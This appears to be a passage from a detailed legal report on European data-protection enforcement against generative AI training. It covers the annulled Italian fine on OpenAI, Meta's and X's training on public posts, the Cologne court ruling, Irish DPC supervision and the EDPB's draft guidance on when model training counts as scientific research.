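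So the Garante found that OpenAI could not show it had identified any legal basis in time. It did not find that legitimate interest was unsuitable for training, and could hardly have considered it ruled out, since it had offered OpenAI that option for users' data in April 2023. It treated the suitability of legitimate interest as a continuing matter for the Irish authority and sent it the file. Chiara makes the same point. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) obscures this by reporting that OpenAI had trained "without an adequate legal basis".

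When assessing how serious the breaches were in its decision, the Garante said non-users had practically no expectation that their data would train a model, which would count against OpenAI in a balancing test. It added that the breach potentially affected the entire Italian population, since anyone might have information on the public web.

OpenAI said it had respected data protection principles from the start. It described ChatGPT as a research preview whose popularity it had not foreseen, and argued that the GDPR applied only once people in the EU had discovered the service. The Garante replied that the test is whether a company intends to offer a service to people in the EU, and that OpenAI had clearly intended to, since it put a free tool online for the whole world. OpenAI also pointed out that it had collected the web data before it offered ChatGPT in the EU. The Garante dated the breach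 from the launch and did not rule on whether the earlier scraping was lawful.

### The one-stop-shop rule

Normally, each national authority enforces the GDPR on its own territory. If a company's processing affects people in several member states, the one-stop-shop rule in Article 56 gives the lead to the authority of the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment. The lead authority conducts the case and consults the other authorities concerned. The EDPB settles disagreements between them. The rule doesn't cover companies without an EU establishment, so each national authority may act against them separately.

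OpenAI was in that position when it launched ChatGPT. It incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the data breach, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened its formal proceedings three weeks earlier and reached its decision almost nine months after the recognition.

The EDPB had considered this kind of change in Opinion 8/2019, at the request of the French and Swedish authorities. It concluded that if a company sets up its main establishment in the EU during an investigation, the company benefits from the one-stop-shop and the authority handling the case must transfer it.

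The Garante read the opinion as covering only ongoing infringements. It kept those it considered finished before 15 February 2024, such as OpenAI's late choice of a legal basis, and sent the Irish authority the ongoing ones, including those concerning the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers. It thus decided when OpenAI had chosen legitimate interest as its legal basis for training, but left the Irish authority to decide whether OpenAI was entitled to rely on it.

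### Why the Court of Rome annulled the decision

OpenAI's appeal automatically suspended the order to run a campaign. On 21 March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million, which it did in May. The judge, Damiana Colla, annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. Her reasoning became public on 28 May.

The judge accepted that the Garante had been entitled to open the case in January 2024, but held that it should have transferred everything once Ireland recognised the subsidiary in February (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The duty to transfer a case ends when the authority adopts a final decision, and the Garante had not yet adopted one.

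Colla rejected the distinction between finished and continuing infringements. The EDPB had written that the questions before it concerned "mainly" continuing infringements, and she took the word to mean that finished ones could also fall under the rule. She objected that the Garante's approach reversed the proper order of a case, since a court would have to examine the infringements before deciding which authority could examine them, and that it would split one investigation among several authorities. She also noted that other national authorities had passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

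The argument from "mainly" is weak because it depends on one adverb in an opinion that does not bind courts, as Colla acknowledged. Her concern about splitting cases is more convincing because the Garante had divided closely connected questions about the same legal basis.

Colla decided only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. The other nine included whether the GDPR had applied from the launch, whether OpenAI had identified a legal basis, whether it had informed people properly and whether the fine was proportionate. She made each side bear its own costs, partly because the questions were new.

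WSGR, a law firm that represented OpenAI, announced that the company had won a "landmark" case. The firm did not claim in its announcement that the court had approved the training.

### Whether anyone can still judge the launch

*Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), by the legal scholar Theodore Christakis and the data protection lawyer Giulio Monga, argues that Colla took the case away from Italy without explaining how Ireland could acquire power over conduct that had ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. A lead authority's competence comes from the company's establishment in its country, so Christakis and Monga doubt that Ireland has competence over that conduct. If they are right, no authority in the EU can punish what OpenAI did at the launch.

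They illustrate the danger with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot developer with no EU establishment, which about a dozen authorities are investigating in parallel. If DeepSeek set up a subsidiary and had it recognised a month before one authority issued a fine, that fine would be invalid, and every other pending case would have to stop.

ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) takes a calmer view of the judgment, writing that the case file "merely changes hands". The EDPB's opinion partly supports this, because it envisages the transferred proceedings continuing before the new lead authority, which makes little sense if that authority cannot decide them. But the opinion is only guidance and cannot give Ireland a power it lacks under the GDPR. Christakis and Monga consider the question unsettled and suggest that the EU Court of Justice may have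 to answer it.

This matters less than the two authors imply for people whose text went into the training data. They are most affected by whether legitimate interest covers the training, which the Garante had already left to Ireland. It may no longer be possible to punish OpenAI for its conduct in the first months, when it told non-users nothing and gave them no way to object.

The Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, when PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* appeared in June 2026. By early December, no appeal or reference to the Court of Justice had come to light. A first-instance judge like Colla may refer a question of EU law to the Court of Justice, whereas a court of last resort normally must if the answer is unclear. An appeal by the Garante would therefore be the most direct route to an answer.

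### European enforcement up to December 2026

The Cross-Border Data Forum article, published just after the annulment, sums up Europe's record on generative AI as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". Its detailed claim is narrower, that Decision 755 was the only final GDPR enforcement action concerning the period when companies launched generative AI to the public. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany had also opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023, and the EDPB had set up a task force. Shortly after the Italian fine, one regulator told the article's author that its own decision on OpenAI would appear "imminently". By March 2026, no authority other than Italy's had published a decision on OpenAI.

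The slogan is wrong as a count of all fines on generative AI companies. In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. It found, among other things, that Luka had not identified a legal basis for its processing by February 2023, when the Garante blocked the service in Italy. It also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the underlying model. The Cross-Border Data Forum article does not mention Luka, possibly because Replika was on the market years before ChatGPT.

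In July 2026, after the article appeared, the Garante also fined Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, €158,000 for inadequate information, a late impact assessment and weak protection of minors, according to the Italian news agency Radiocor.

| Company | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Garante restricts processing, March 2023 | Suspended in April 2023, on conditions |
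| Meta | Irish authority secures a pause in training on users' public posts, June 2024 | Meta resumed in May 2025 with more safeguards |
| X | Irish authority goes to court over training on users' public posts, August 2024 | X agreed to stop permanently |
| OpenAI | Garante imposes €15 million fine, November 2024 | Annulled in March 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Garante blocks the service, January 2025 | Still blocked in March 2026 |
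| Luka | Garante imposes €5 million fine, April 2025 | No annulment known |
| Character Technologies | Garante imposes €158,000 fine, July 2026 | No annulment known |

All the fines in the table are Italian, and the two that may still stand are much smaller than the one that was annulled. Measures other than fines changed more than the fines did. Within weeks of the March 2023 order, OpenAI had published a notice about training and given non-users a way to object, and the annulment three years later did not undo either change.

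In the same month as the Rome judgment, a Luxembourg court also annulled a €746 million GDPR fine on Amazon over targeted advertising, because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. The court largely upheld the findings that Amazon had broken the law. By contrast, Colla made no findings about OpenAI's conduct, so a regulator investigating another developer can cite the Garante's reasoning on legal basis but has no judgment to support it.

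## Meta and X: training on users' public posts

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which took over the Italian file on OpenAI, is also the lead authority for Meta and X. Both companies set out to train language models on their European users' public posts without asking for consent. Meta told the DPC about its plan in advance, waited almost a year and started with extra safeguards. X had already started when the DPC took it to court. The DPC has not decided in either case whether legitimate interest covers the training. A German court, which had eleven days to consider the question, has given the most detailed answer so far.

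### Meta's pause and its revised plan

In March 2024 Meta told the DPC that it wanted to train its language model, Llama, on content that adults had shared publicly on Facebook and Instagram. In June it emailed users about a new privacy policy that would allow this from 26 June. The law professor Pesch recounts in *AI hot mess* (2025) that the privacy group noyb then complained to authorities in eleven member states, objecting that the policy also covered non-public data and gave people no effective right to have their data forgotten. Meta answered that it would use only public content, and none from minors.

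The DPC had concerns of its own, and Meta paused the plan that month. The DPC then asked the EDPB for the guidance that became Opinion 28/2024. Meta came back with a revised plan in February 2025 and later set a new starting date, 27 May. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), published six days before that date, lists what Meta had changed. Among other things, it had:

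- notified all users in both 2024 and 2025, and given them more time to react;
- simplified the objection form and made it work inside the apps and in every European country;
- told users how to switch all their published posts from public to private;
- updated its measures for removing identifying details, filtering the datasets and filtering the model's output;
- updated its risk assessments, including the one on legitimate interest.

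The DPC also required Meta to report on how well these safeguards worked, and expected the report in October 2025.

### How the objection form worked

Meta announced the new date on 14 April 2025, which left users about six weeks to object. It emailed them that it would use everything they had shared publicly since opening their accounts, as well as their interactions with its AI features. Users were included by default. They could keep their posts out of the training data by making them private, or by filling in the objection form, which let them leave the posts public.

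The objection form protected only the objector's own account. Pesch quotes Meta's information page, according to which Llama could still learn from data about an objector in other users' public posts or captions. People without an account could not object to training on what others had posted about them. Schools, clubs and companies could not object on behalf of their pages.

If the choir in the invented example had announced Tomas Berg's multiple sclerosis on a public Facebook page instead of its own forum, Berg could not have used the form to keep the post out of the training data, even if he had a Facebook account. The choir could not have used the form for this either, and could only have hidden or deleted the post.

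### The interest and the need for users' posts

On 12 May 2025, the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to block the training. The court heard the case on 22 May and rejected the application the next day (15 UKl 2/25). It published its reasons on 27 May, the day Meta started training. The association had limited its application to public posts, so the judges did not examine Meta's use of people's conversations with its AI.

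The court applied the usual three-step test. It accepted Meta's commercial interest in offering an assistant that answers questions in chats, helps people plan holidays, drafts texts and takes account of regional customs. It considered this interest real rather than speculative because Meta wanted to start at once.

On necessity, the association argued that Meta could train on anonymised or synthetic data, or only on users' conversations with its AI, and that it had to show a need for every item. According to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, the court accepted that these alternatives would lead to an "inferior product". It also refused to set impossible conditions, since these would rule out legitimate interest as a basis for AI training. Web scraping was no alternative either, because it would intrude more on people's rights and would not supply the regional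 material Meta wanted.

The court thus sided with the developer on two points the EDPB has left unclear. It held that an alternative has to work as well as the original plan, and that the developer does not have to justify each post. But the finding depends heavily on Meta's own account of what it needed. Pesch doubts that anyone, including Meta, knew whether social media posts would noticeably improve the model.

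### What users had to expect

The court found that users had to expect AI training only for posts published on or after 26 June 2024, the start date Meta had announced that month. Meta soon withdrew the announcement, but the court considered Meta's basic intention clear by then.

The court found no such expectation for older posts, because many people had long been unfamiliar with AI training and Meta's terms contained protections against scraping. It also declined to infer what people can reasonably expect from the industry's practice of taking text from the web, since that practice may itself be improper. This avoids the circular reasoning in the EDPB's later draft.

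The court's own rule has a similar weakness, because a company can create the expectation by announcing its plans. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who spoke at the hearing as Meta's local regulator, would rather have counted from 27 May 2025. He also thought people were much less likely to expect their posts to be used to build a model that anyone can use than to improve an existing service.

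### The weight of the opt-out

The court then weighed the interests separately for three kinds of posts.

| Post | What the person could do | Why Meta's interest prevailed |
|---|---|---|
| Their own, from 26 June 2024 | Object or make it private | They had to expect the training |
| Their own, older | Object or make it private | They had an effective way out |
| Someone else's post about them | Nothing, unless the account holder acted | The intrusion was slight and specific harm unlikely |

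For the older posts, the ruling depended almost entirely on the form users could fill in to object. The court found that an average user could complete it easily and that six weeks were enough time to do so. It acknowledged that users could hardly judge the technical questions behind that choice, but reasoned that anyone in doubt was free to object. The court treated the failed objections reported by the association as isolated problems, relying on Meta's statement that the form worked apart from the usual error rates.

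Two people who attended the hearing, one of them on the association's side, told Pesch that Meta's statements lacked the form German law requires for an affirmation in lieu of an oath, in which lying is a criminal offence. Pesch concedes that the court could still have used them as ordinary statements, but it would have had to explain why it believed them.

The court acknowledged that an opt-out form could not help people named in someone else's post. It considered the intrusion on them slight because the posts were already public and searchable, and because a detail that appears only once in the training data would probably not resurface in the model's answers. The court therefore treated the opt-out as decisive for people who had one, yet accepted the training without it for those who did not. This is hard to defend, since the people without an opt-out had never chosen to publish anything.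 The court also counted the AI Act's aim of European leadership in trustworthy AI in Meta's favour, although it noted that the Act leaves the GDPR's requirements untouched.

### Sensitive data about other people

The court had no doubt that the dataset would contain sensitive data. It cited an EU Court of Justice ruling that a single sensitive item can bring a whole dataset under the Article 9 ban if the controller collects the items without separating them. It applied the exception for data that people have manifestly made public, but only to what users had posted about themselves.

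For sensitive details in other people's posts, the court, like the EDPB, relied on the search-engine judgment *GC and Others*. It concluded that if a developer does not target sensitive data, the ban takes effect only once the person asks for the data to be removed from the post or the training dataset. The EDPB's draft is stricter, since developers are expected to filter from the start. Under the Cologne approach, Berg would have to find the choir's post and write to Meta before the ban protected him, and by then the model might already have been trained on it.

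The court's main argument was that a literal reading would make large-scale AI training impossible in Europe. It reasoned that legislators knew how much data such training needs when they passed the AI Act and created no exception for it, so they must have thought it lawful. But the Act does contain an express exception for some uses of sensitive data in high-risk systems, so one could just as well conclude that legislators would have written an exception for large-scale training if they had wanted one. The court acknowledged that the question might have to go to the Court of Justice in ordinary proceedings.

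### The Digital Markets Act claim

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) forbids very large platforms from combining personal data from their different services without the user's consent. The association argued that Meta would do this by putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training dataset.

The court read "combine" as linking data about the same person across services, for instance to build an advertising profile. Under that reading, adding partly de-identified posts to an unstructured dataset does not combine data. The judges conceded that some German scholars disagree and that the rule's purpose, to stop large platforms exploiting the data they can pool, supports the opposite reading.

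Meta had supported its reading with a short excerpt from an unpublished European Commission decision about its advertising model. Pesch's sources say that the judges, after seeing the excerpt, said at the hearing that the plan would clearly violate the DMA. They decided the opposite the next day. Judges may change their minds after a hearing, and the court wrote that the excerpt did not settle whether the definition was exhaustive. Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta's AI training* (2025) nevertheless presents the Commission decision as supporting the court on AI training. According to Pesch, the full decision, published in June 2025, does not elaborate on the scope of the rule.

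### What the ruling settles

The ruling settled only that Meta could start on 27 May. In urgent proceedings, a court reviews the case summarily, and a party only has to show that its facts are more likely true than not. The Cologne judges also could not refer questions to the Court of Justice. The association can still bring an ordinary action, in which a court would examine the evidence fully. A preliminary review cannot provide the "much-needed legal certainty" that Freshfields credits to the judgment.

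Freshfields argues more convincingly on the substance that many developers train on personal data without offering any way to object, and that a general ban would make training in Europe virtually impossible. Pesch, a severe critic of the judgment, also grants that Meta gave its users more control than its rivals did. But the association had asked the court to stop only training based on legitimate interest. Meta had written to all its users about the opt-out, so it could have asked for consent in the same message. It would then have had far fewer posts to train on, and the court did not calculate how much worse that would have made the assistant.

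The Hamburg commissioner had meanwhile begun his own urgent procedure. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), he intended to keep Meta from training on data about people in Germany for at least three months. He dropped the procedure after the judgment to keep the European position consistent. A Dutch foundation, SOMI, then asked a court in Schleswig to stop the training already under way. The court dismissed the application in August 2025 because SOMI had known of the plan since April and had waited too long, so it did not rule on whether the training was lawful. noyb had sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter in May and was considering a European class action. No judgment in ordinary proceedings had come to light by early December 2026.

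### X and the data behind Grok

Euronews reported that in July 2024 X changed its settings so that users in the EU had to opt out to keep their public posts from training Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. According to the DPC, the processing had begun on 7 May. Unlike Meta's users, people on X had little chance to object before it started.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) applied to the Irish High Court for an urgent order against X, the first such application by a lead authority, according to *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). On 8 August X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. The court struck out the case on 4 September after X made that undertaking permanent (Data Protection Commission, 2024). X also had to delete the data, according to The Journal.

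The undertaking covered only data from those twelve weeks, although Euronews described the outcome as a permanent end to the collection of EU users' data for AI training. Because X settled, the court never ruled on whether the company had a legal basis.

On 11 April 2025, the Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2025) opened a formal inquiry into the use of EU users' public posts to train Grok. It is examining whether the processing was lawful, whether X told people enough about it, and whether training was compatible with the purpose for which X had collected the posts. According to the DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), X had answered several rounds of questions by the end of 2025 and the DPC was still gathering information. No decision had come to light by early December 2026. A second inquiry into X, opened in February 2026, concerns sexualised images that people apparently made with Grok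 rather than its training.

X is formally in the worse position because an inquiry can end in a fine or an order. The inquiry is also the most likely way for the DPC to reach a reasoned decision on training with public posts, which would matter to Meta as well.

### The DPC's supervision of AI products

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) handled Meta's case with its usual method for new products. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the DPC's September review of its AI supervision from 2021 to 2025, describes this method as a voluntary, "engagement-driven" model and compares it to a regulatory sandbox, where companies develop products under a regulator's supervision. A company submits its plans and risk assessments before launch, and the DPC identifies problems and recommends changes. If this fails, the DPC can still open an inquiry or use its other powers.

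Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that the review covers around 180 AI products and services. Poor transparency was by far the most prominent fault, and 72% of the supervision decisions involved it. Some companies said little for reasons they considered good, such as the risk that fraudsters might learn to evade a detection system. The DPC insists that companies inform people before the processing starts, and that explaining it later does not make up for failing to do so. It also objects to notices that are hard to find or concern features people do not use.

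The DPC asks companies that rely on legitimate interest for training to carry out the balancing test, and then examines the result. *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis* (Newman, 2026) reports that a DPC commissioner said the authority can review whether developers apply the test correctly. The DPC has published no such assessment for Meta.

The DPC's demands, including those on objection, are clearest in individual cases such as LinkedIn's. In March 2025, LinkedIn told the DPC that it wanted to train models on its European members' data from November. After the DPC intervened, LinkedIn explained the opt-out more clearly, used fewer kinds of data from a shorter period, and strengthened its measures to exclude members under 18. It also added filters for pages and groups where people might share sensitive information, such as trade union content. LinkedIn had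 to report on the safeguards within five months of starting training.

### The commitments of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced the results of talks about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for users and may need access to their email or messages. Several companies had planned to train models on data that their agents or similar tools extracted from private messages. They have now promised not to, according to the *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026).

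The DPC declared that training on private communications "is not compliant with the GDPR", a stronger position than it has ever taken on public posts. One of its reasons was that the other person in a conversation probably doesn't know that an agent is reading it. Several companies also made commitments on sensitive data, but talks on that subject continue. The DPC reminded people that they can opt out of training.

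The DPC did not name the companies or publish the commitments. In September 2025 Meta stated on its information page that it did not train on private messages unless someone in the chat shared them with its AI. The DPC's statement does not make clear whether Meta is one of the companies or whether that exception still applies.

### The case for negotiating, and its price

Negotiation achieved more than a formal inquiry probably would have. It delayed Meta's training by eleven months, and Meta's users received notices and a working form before the company used their posts. It also reduced the data LinkedIn took in. The December commitments, if the companies keep them, will stop a far more intrusive practice. Formal inquiries can be slow, as the X inquiry shows, and developers cannot easily remove data from a trained model, so a change made before training helps the people concerned more than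 a fine years later.

Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. Meta's legitimate-interest assessment could show how the company weighed its users' interests against its own, but the DPC has publicly said only that Meta updated it. Outsiders also cannot check how many names the de-identification misses or how often the output filter fails. Meta's report on these questions was due in October 2025, but the DPC's annual report describes it as due once Meta has completed a training run with European data, and does not explain the change.

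The legal status of the training is also unclear. The DPC states that it has "not approved or found compliant" the training at either Meta or LinkedIn. Before the training began, Barczentewicz's *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data* had interpreted a DPC statement as implying that the DPC did not object to Meta's plan, including the reliance on legitimate interest. The Cologne court cited the DPC's decision not to prohibit the training to support its own conclusion. It also credited the EDPB with working out Meta's safeguards over several months, although the EDPB had supplied only general criteria. The Hamburg commissioner then dropped his case, citing the court. The DPC, the court and the commissioner thus let the training go ahead without fully examining whether it was lawful.

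Pesch suggests that companies could obtain the missing evidence by first training and testing models purely for research, under the GDPR's more generous rules for that purpose, and showing regulators what the models retain. This would be a safeguard only if the research stayed separate from the product.

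## When model training counts as scientific research in Europe

Pesch's suggestion that companies first train test models purely for research depends on where research ends and product development begins. The GDPR's preamble gives scientific research a broad meaning that includes technological development, applied research and privately funded work, but its articles do not define the term. Wyber notes in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (2026) that no EU law yet defines it in its operative provisions.

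The most detailed guidance is the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), which the regulators adopted as a draft on 15 April. They took comments until 25 June, according to Hogan Lovells (2026), and the EDPB lists Meta among the respondents. The EDPB had apparently not published a final version by early December 2026. EU legislators are about to negotiate a legal definition of scientific research for the GDPR itself, which may overtake the draft. In its *Position Statement Digital Omnibus*, published on 27 November, Science Europe asks them to define research by its methods rather than its expected usefulness.

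### The six factors

The EDPB accepts the broad reading but will not stretch the term "beyond its common meaning". From existing sources, such as the European code of conduct for research integrity, it has distilled six factors:

1. **Method.** The researchers work systematically, usually from a plan with a hypothesis. Exploratory work needs only a stated objective.
2. **Ethical standards.** They follow the standards of their field, which include respect for people's autonomy, consent to take part, transparency and oversight.
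3. **Verifiability.** They open their hypotheses, methods, data and conclusions to criticism, normally through peer review, and share the results now or later. Trade secrets and intellectual property can justify limits on access to the results.
4. **Independence.** They choose their own questions and methods, are free to publish, and have a doctorate or proven experience in the field. Company staff can meet this factor.
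5. **Aim.** They intend to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing, though they may want to make money as well.
6. **Contribution.** The work could add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways.

A project that meets all six factors is presumed to be scientific research. If any factor is missing, the controller has to justify why the project is still research. Each factor the project does meet strengthens that case, but the EDPB sets no minimum number. The controller carries the burden of proof in both situations, because it must show that all six factors are present to rely on the presumption.

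In one of the EDPB's hypothetical examples, a start-up wants to study bias in generative models and applies to a foundation that funds only projects with established methods, ethical review and public results. The start-up forms a joint group with a university faculty, the university's ethics board reviews the plan, and the group publishes a peer-reviewed paper. The EDPB considers this scientific research, and the start-up may use the results commercially.

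The EDPB also gives an opposite example, which it does not accept as research. A retailer analyses what its online customers buy, how often they visit and how many return, to plan its marketing. Its own marketing staff do the work, nobody outside reviews it or sees the results, and the only aim is commercial.

Most model development falls between the two. The EDPB does not specify whether the group in the bias study trains a model on people's text or only tests existing models, which limits the study's value as a precedent. Almost everything that makes the study scientific comes from outside the start-up, through the foundation's conditions, the ethics board and the faculty. A company working alone would have to show that it had its own equivalents.

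### Reuse, storage and the balancing test

One advantage of research status is that reusing existing data for research counts as compatible with the original purpose. The EDPB explains that this does not apply in reverse, so a company that collected data for research and later wants to use them for a product must apply the ordinary compatibility test in Article 6(4).

Researchers can often rely on the legal basis that covered the original collection, such as legitimate interest. They usually can't if that basis was a legal obligation, or if it was consent, because people who agreed to one use have not agreed to another. So a platform that obtained its users' consent to personalise their feeds would need a new legal basis before its researchers trained a model on the same data.

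Under the storage extension, a researcher may keep identifiable data for specific future projects, or at least for a foreseeable area of research, but not for "generic scientific research purposes". A developer that keeps a web crawl in case a future model needs it would not qualify. A company that uses one archive for both its experiments and its products would not qualify either, because the extension covers data kept only for research.

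For a private developer, the most valuable benefit of doing research is probably the weight it adds in the balancing test. Relying on legitimate interest still requires meeting the three conditions that the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) confirmed in their final version on 10 November. But the controller can often give its interest significant weight if the purpose is genuine research, even if it hopes to profit. People's reasonable expectations still count, and the EDPB suggests consulting organisations that represent them.

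The draft is unclear about how safeguards affect this balance. Article 89 requires researchers to adopt safeguards, and the EDPB tells them to take these into account before weighing the remaining risks. But according to a footnote, only measures that go beyond the GDPR's requirements can mitigate the effect on people. Because Article 89 safeguards are mandatory, a strict reading of the footnote would give research teams no credit for them. The main text suggests that the EDPB did not mean this, but the final version should say so.

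### Notice, erasure and objection

Article 14(5)(b) allows a researcher who did not obtain data from the people concerned to skip notifying them individually in three situations, all of which the EDPB interprets narrowly.

Notice may be impossible, which the EDPB expects to be rare. It might happen if a researcher cannot find contact details despite reasonable efforts.

Researchers may also be exempt from notifying people if doing so would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB mentions large numbers of people, outdated contact details and datasets more than ten years old as relevant factors, but rules out the exception if the researcher can easily and lawfully obtain many of the addresses, for example from a public register. The researcher has to weigh the effort of notifying people against the effect on them of not being told.

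Finally, notifying people may seriously impair the research. The EDPB gives the example of a study of reports by teachers, doctors and police officers who suspect parents of child abuse. The parents would inevitably object if the researchers told them, and the study would fail.

Model developers will mostly rely on disproportionate effort. The third situation fits them less well, though some might argue that people would object in large numbers if they knew. The abuse study depends on a small group of people who all have the same reason to object, whereas many people's posts can be removed from a language model's training data with little effect.

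The researcher should still inform the public in every case. The EDPB suggests using websites, newspapers, broadcasting, posters in places the people concerned visit, and associations such as patient organisations. A notice through a multiple sclerosis society might reach Tomas Berg, the man in the invented choir post. But a university that had crawled billions of pages would not know to contact the society unless it had already noticed his diagnosis in the data.

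When someone asks for erasure, researchers have to assess whether that particular deletion would seriously impair their work. The EDPB considers a refusal easier to justify in a small study, where each participant matters to the outcome, than in a large one. In its example, an institute studying the history of an open-source program may refuse to remove a developer's former first name from the record because it has to show who worked on the program at the time.

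This reasoning leaves a developer little room to refuse to delete Berg's post from its training data. A developer that defends its crawl by pointing out that no individual matters to the model can hardly argue that the research would fail without that post. The EDPB accepts reproducibility as a reason for keeping data, but other scientists could still check a finding about a language model if the dataset lost two sentences out of several trillion tokens. The exception may matter more once a model has trained on the post, because removing it from the model is much harder.

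On objections, the draft favours private researchers more than the wording of Article 21(6) might suggest. The EDPB would let companies that rely on legitimate interest refuse objections, as researchers carrying out public-interest tasks can, provided the company's interest coincides with a public one. The company must show that it strictly needs the data and consider the objector's particular situation, such as a rare disease that makes a person identifiable even after researchers have replaced the name with a code. Berg could make a similar argument, since people in a small town would recognise him without his name.

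### Two routes for sensitive data

Research does not by itself lift the ban on using special categories of data. The EDPB describes two main routes for researchers who do not have the explicit consent of the people concerned.

The first route is national or EU law. The EDPB lists provisions in Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Iceland, Italy and Sweden, among others, that permit the use of sensitive data for research, but it has not reviewed them. The researcher must show that the law covers the project and that the project has the safeguards the law requires. If the project creates risks the legislators did not foresee, the researcher may have to add more. This could easily apply to language models, since legislators writing a rule for patient registers may not have foreseen a program that can repeat a patient's details to anyone who asks.

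The other route is the exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves. The EDPB interprets this strictly, requiring that the person intended, by a clear and deliberate act, to make the information accessible to the general public. For social media, researchers should check the platform's settings to verify that posts become public only after the user has actively and knowingly chosen this. If someone has made one fact about their health public, the exception does not cover their other health data.

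The EDPB illustrates this with a private institute that studies how social media affect young adults' wellbeing and wants to use health information from their public profiles. The institute learns from the platform's privacy policy that profiles are private by default. It then replaces the users' names with codes, informs them through the platform and lets them object. The EDPB also accepts a study of political opinions that politicians have published on their own accounts.

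Both projects work with known sources and known authors, whereas the maker of a web crawl would have to establish who wrote each sensitive sentence, and under which settings, across millions of sites. Berg's diagnosis would not qualify because another choir member posted it. The remaining options are national law or the argument about scraping that the EDPB has developed from the search-engine judgment *GC and Others*. The EDPB limits its scraping draft to private entities, so a public university could cite the judgment but not the draft.

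### What Article 89 demands in return

Every benefit of research status depends on safeguards under Article 89. For the EDPB, the most important ones concern how identifiable the data is. Researchers should use anonymous data if that is good enough for the purpose, pseudonymised data if it is not, and directly identifying data only if they strictly need it. They have to decide which to use when they plan the project, use up-to-date methods, and keep checking that the methods still work, especially after combining datasets.

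The EDPB treats replacing names as optional for commercial developers who scrape the web, but expects researchers to do it by default. A developer that claims research status therefore has to explain why its model must learn from real names. It could justify keeping the names of politicians or scientists, for the reasons that apply to any general-purpose model, but hardly those of private individuals such as choir members.

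The EDPB also offers a long list of further safeguards from which researchers should choose according to the risk. They include:

- a review board, on which the people concerned may have representatives;
- an unconditional right to object;
- a secure environment in which approved researchers can work with the data but not take copies away;
- contracts that limit what a recipient may do with the data;
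- penalties for trying to identify people;
- a promise that the results will not affect the participants personally.

Some of these suit model training better than others. Researchers can easily offer an unconditional right to object before training, but people can use it only if they know about the project. The promise about results would be hard to keep if the researchers released a model that could reproduce its training text, because anyone could then use the model to look for information about a participant.

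### A university, a company and a non-profit

The EDPB does not apply its factors to the training of a language model. The table shows how three typical projects would probably fare.

| Factor | University model with published methods | Commercial model with undisclosed data | Non-profit's open dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Yes, with a research plan | Yes | Yes, with a documented recipe |
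| Ethical standards | Yes, if an ethics board reviews the data collection | Doubtful without outside review | Doubtful without outside review |
| Verifiability | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independence | Yes | Depends on the staff's freedom to publish | Depends on the funders' influence |
| Aim | Yes | Mixed, which the EDPB permits | Yes |
| Contribution | Depends on the question | Often | Yes, if researchers can use it |

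The university has the strongest case, provided it trains the model to find something out. If it trained a chatbot to answer students' questions about enrolment, it would be in much the same position as the retailer. Ethical standards need the most attention, since the people whose text is in a web crawl have not agreed to take part in a study. An ethics board could still approve the project, but it would need to consider those people rather than treat the crawl as mere material.

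Verifiability also conflicts with privacy, since other scientists can check a model most thoroughly if they have its training data, and publishing the data exposes the people in them. The EDPB considers publishing directly identifying data appropriate only with consent or in certain fields, such as research on politicians. AI2 released the training data for Olmo 3, which makes the model unusually easy to examine but also passes on any personal text that the filters missed. A European university would be safer publishing its code and methods and letting other researchers inspect the training text under supervision.

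Public universities are public authorities, so they cannot rely on legitimate interest when they carry out their tasks. They need a law that gives them a research task in the public interest. The EDPB mentions Sweden's higher education act and France's research code as possible examples of such laws.

*SHARE* (2026) presents a real project close to the university case, a set of language models for research and education in the social sciences and humanities. Its developers acknowledge that the training texts include authors' names in academic references. They rely on the public-interest basis, arguing that nobody can do research in these fields without naming authors. This is a good argument that the names are necessary, but the public-interest basis also requires a law that gives the developers their task, and their argument doesn't cite one. Scholarly texts also discuss living people other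 than their authors, and the need to cite sources doesn't explain why a model should learn about them.

The company also has some arguments. The GDPR's preamble is broadly worded, and large developers employ highly qualified scientists, run careful experiments, and sometimes publish findings that others build on.

The main obstacle is that the training data is secret. The EDPB allows companies to protect trade secrets when they share results, but the factor also requires that others can criticise the methods and data. They cannot do so from a report that gives only benchmark scores and a sentence about "publicly available data". Missing one factor would not by itself disqualify the work, but the company would probably also struggle to show outside ethical review and staff freedom to publish. It would then have to prove that the work was research with about half of the factors against it or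 in doubt.

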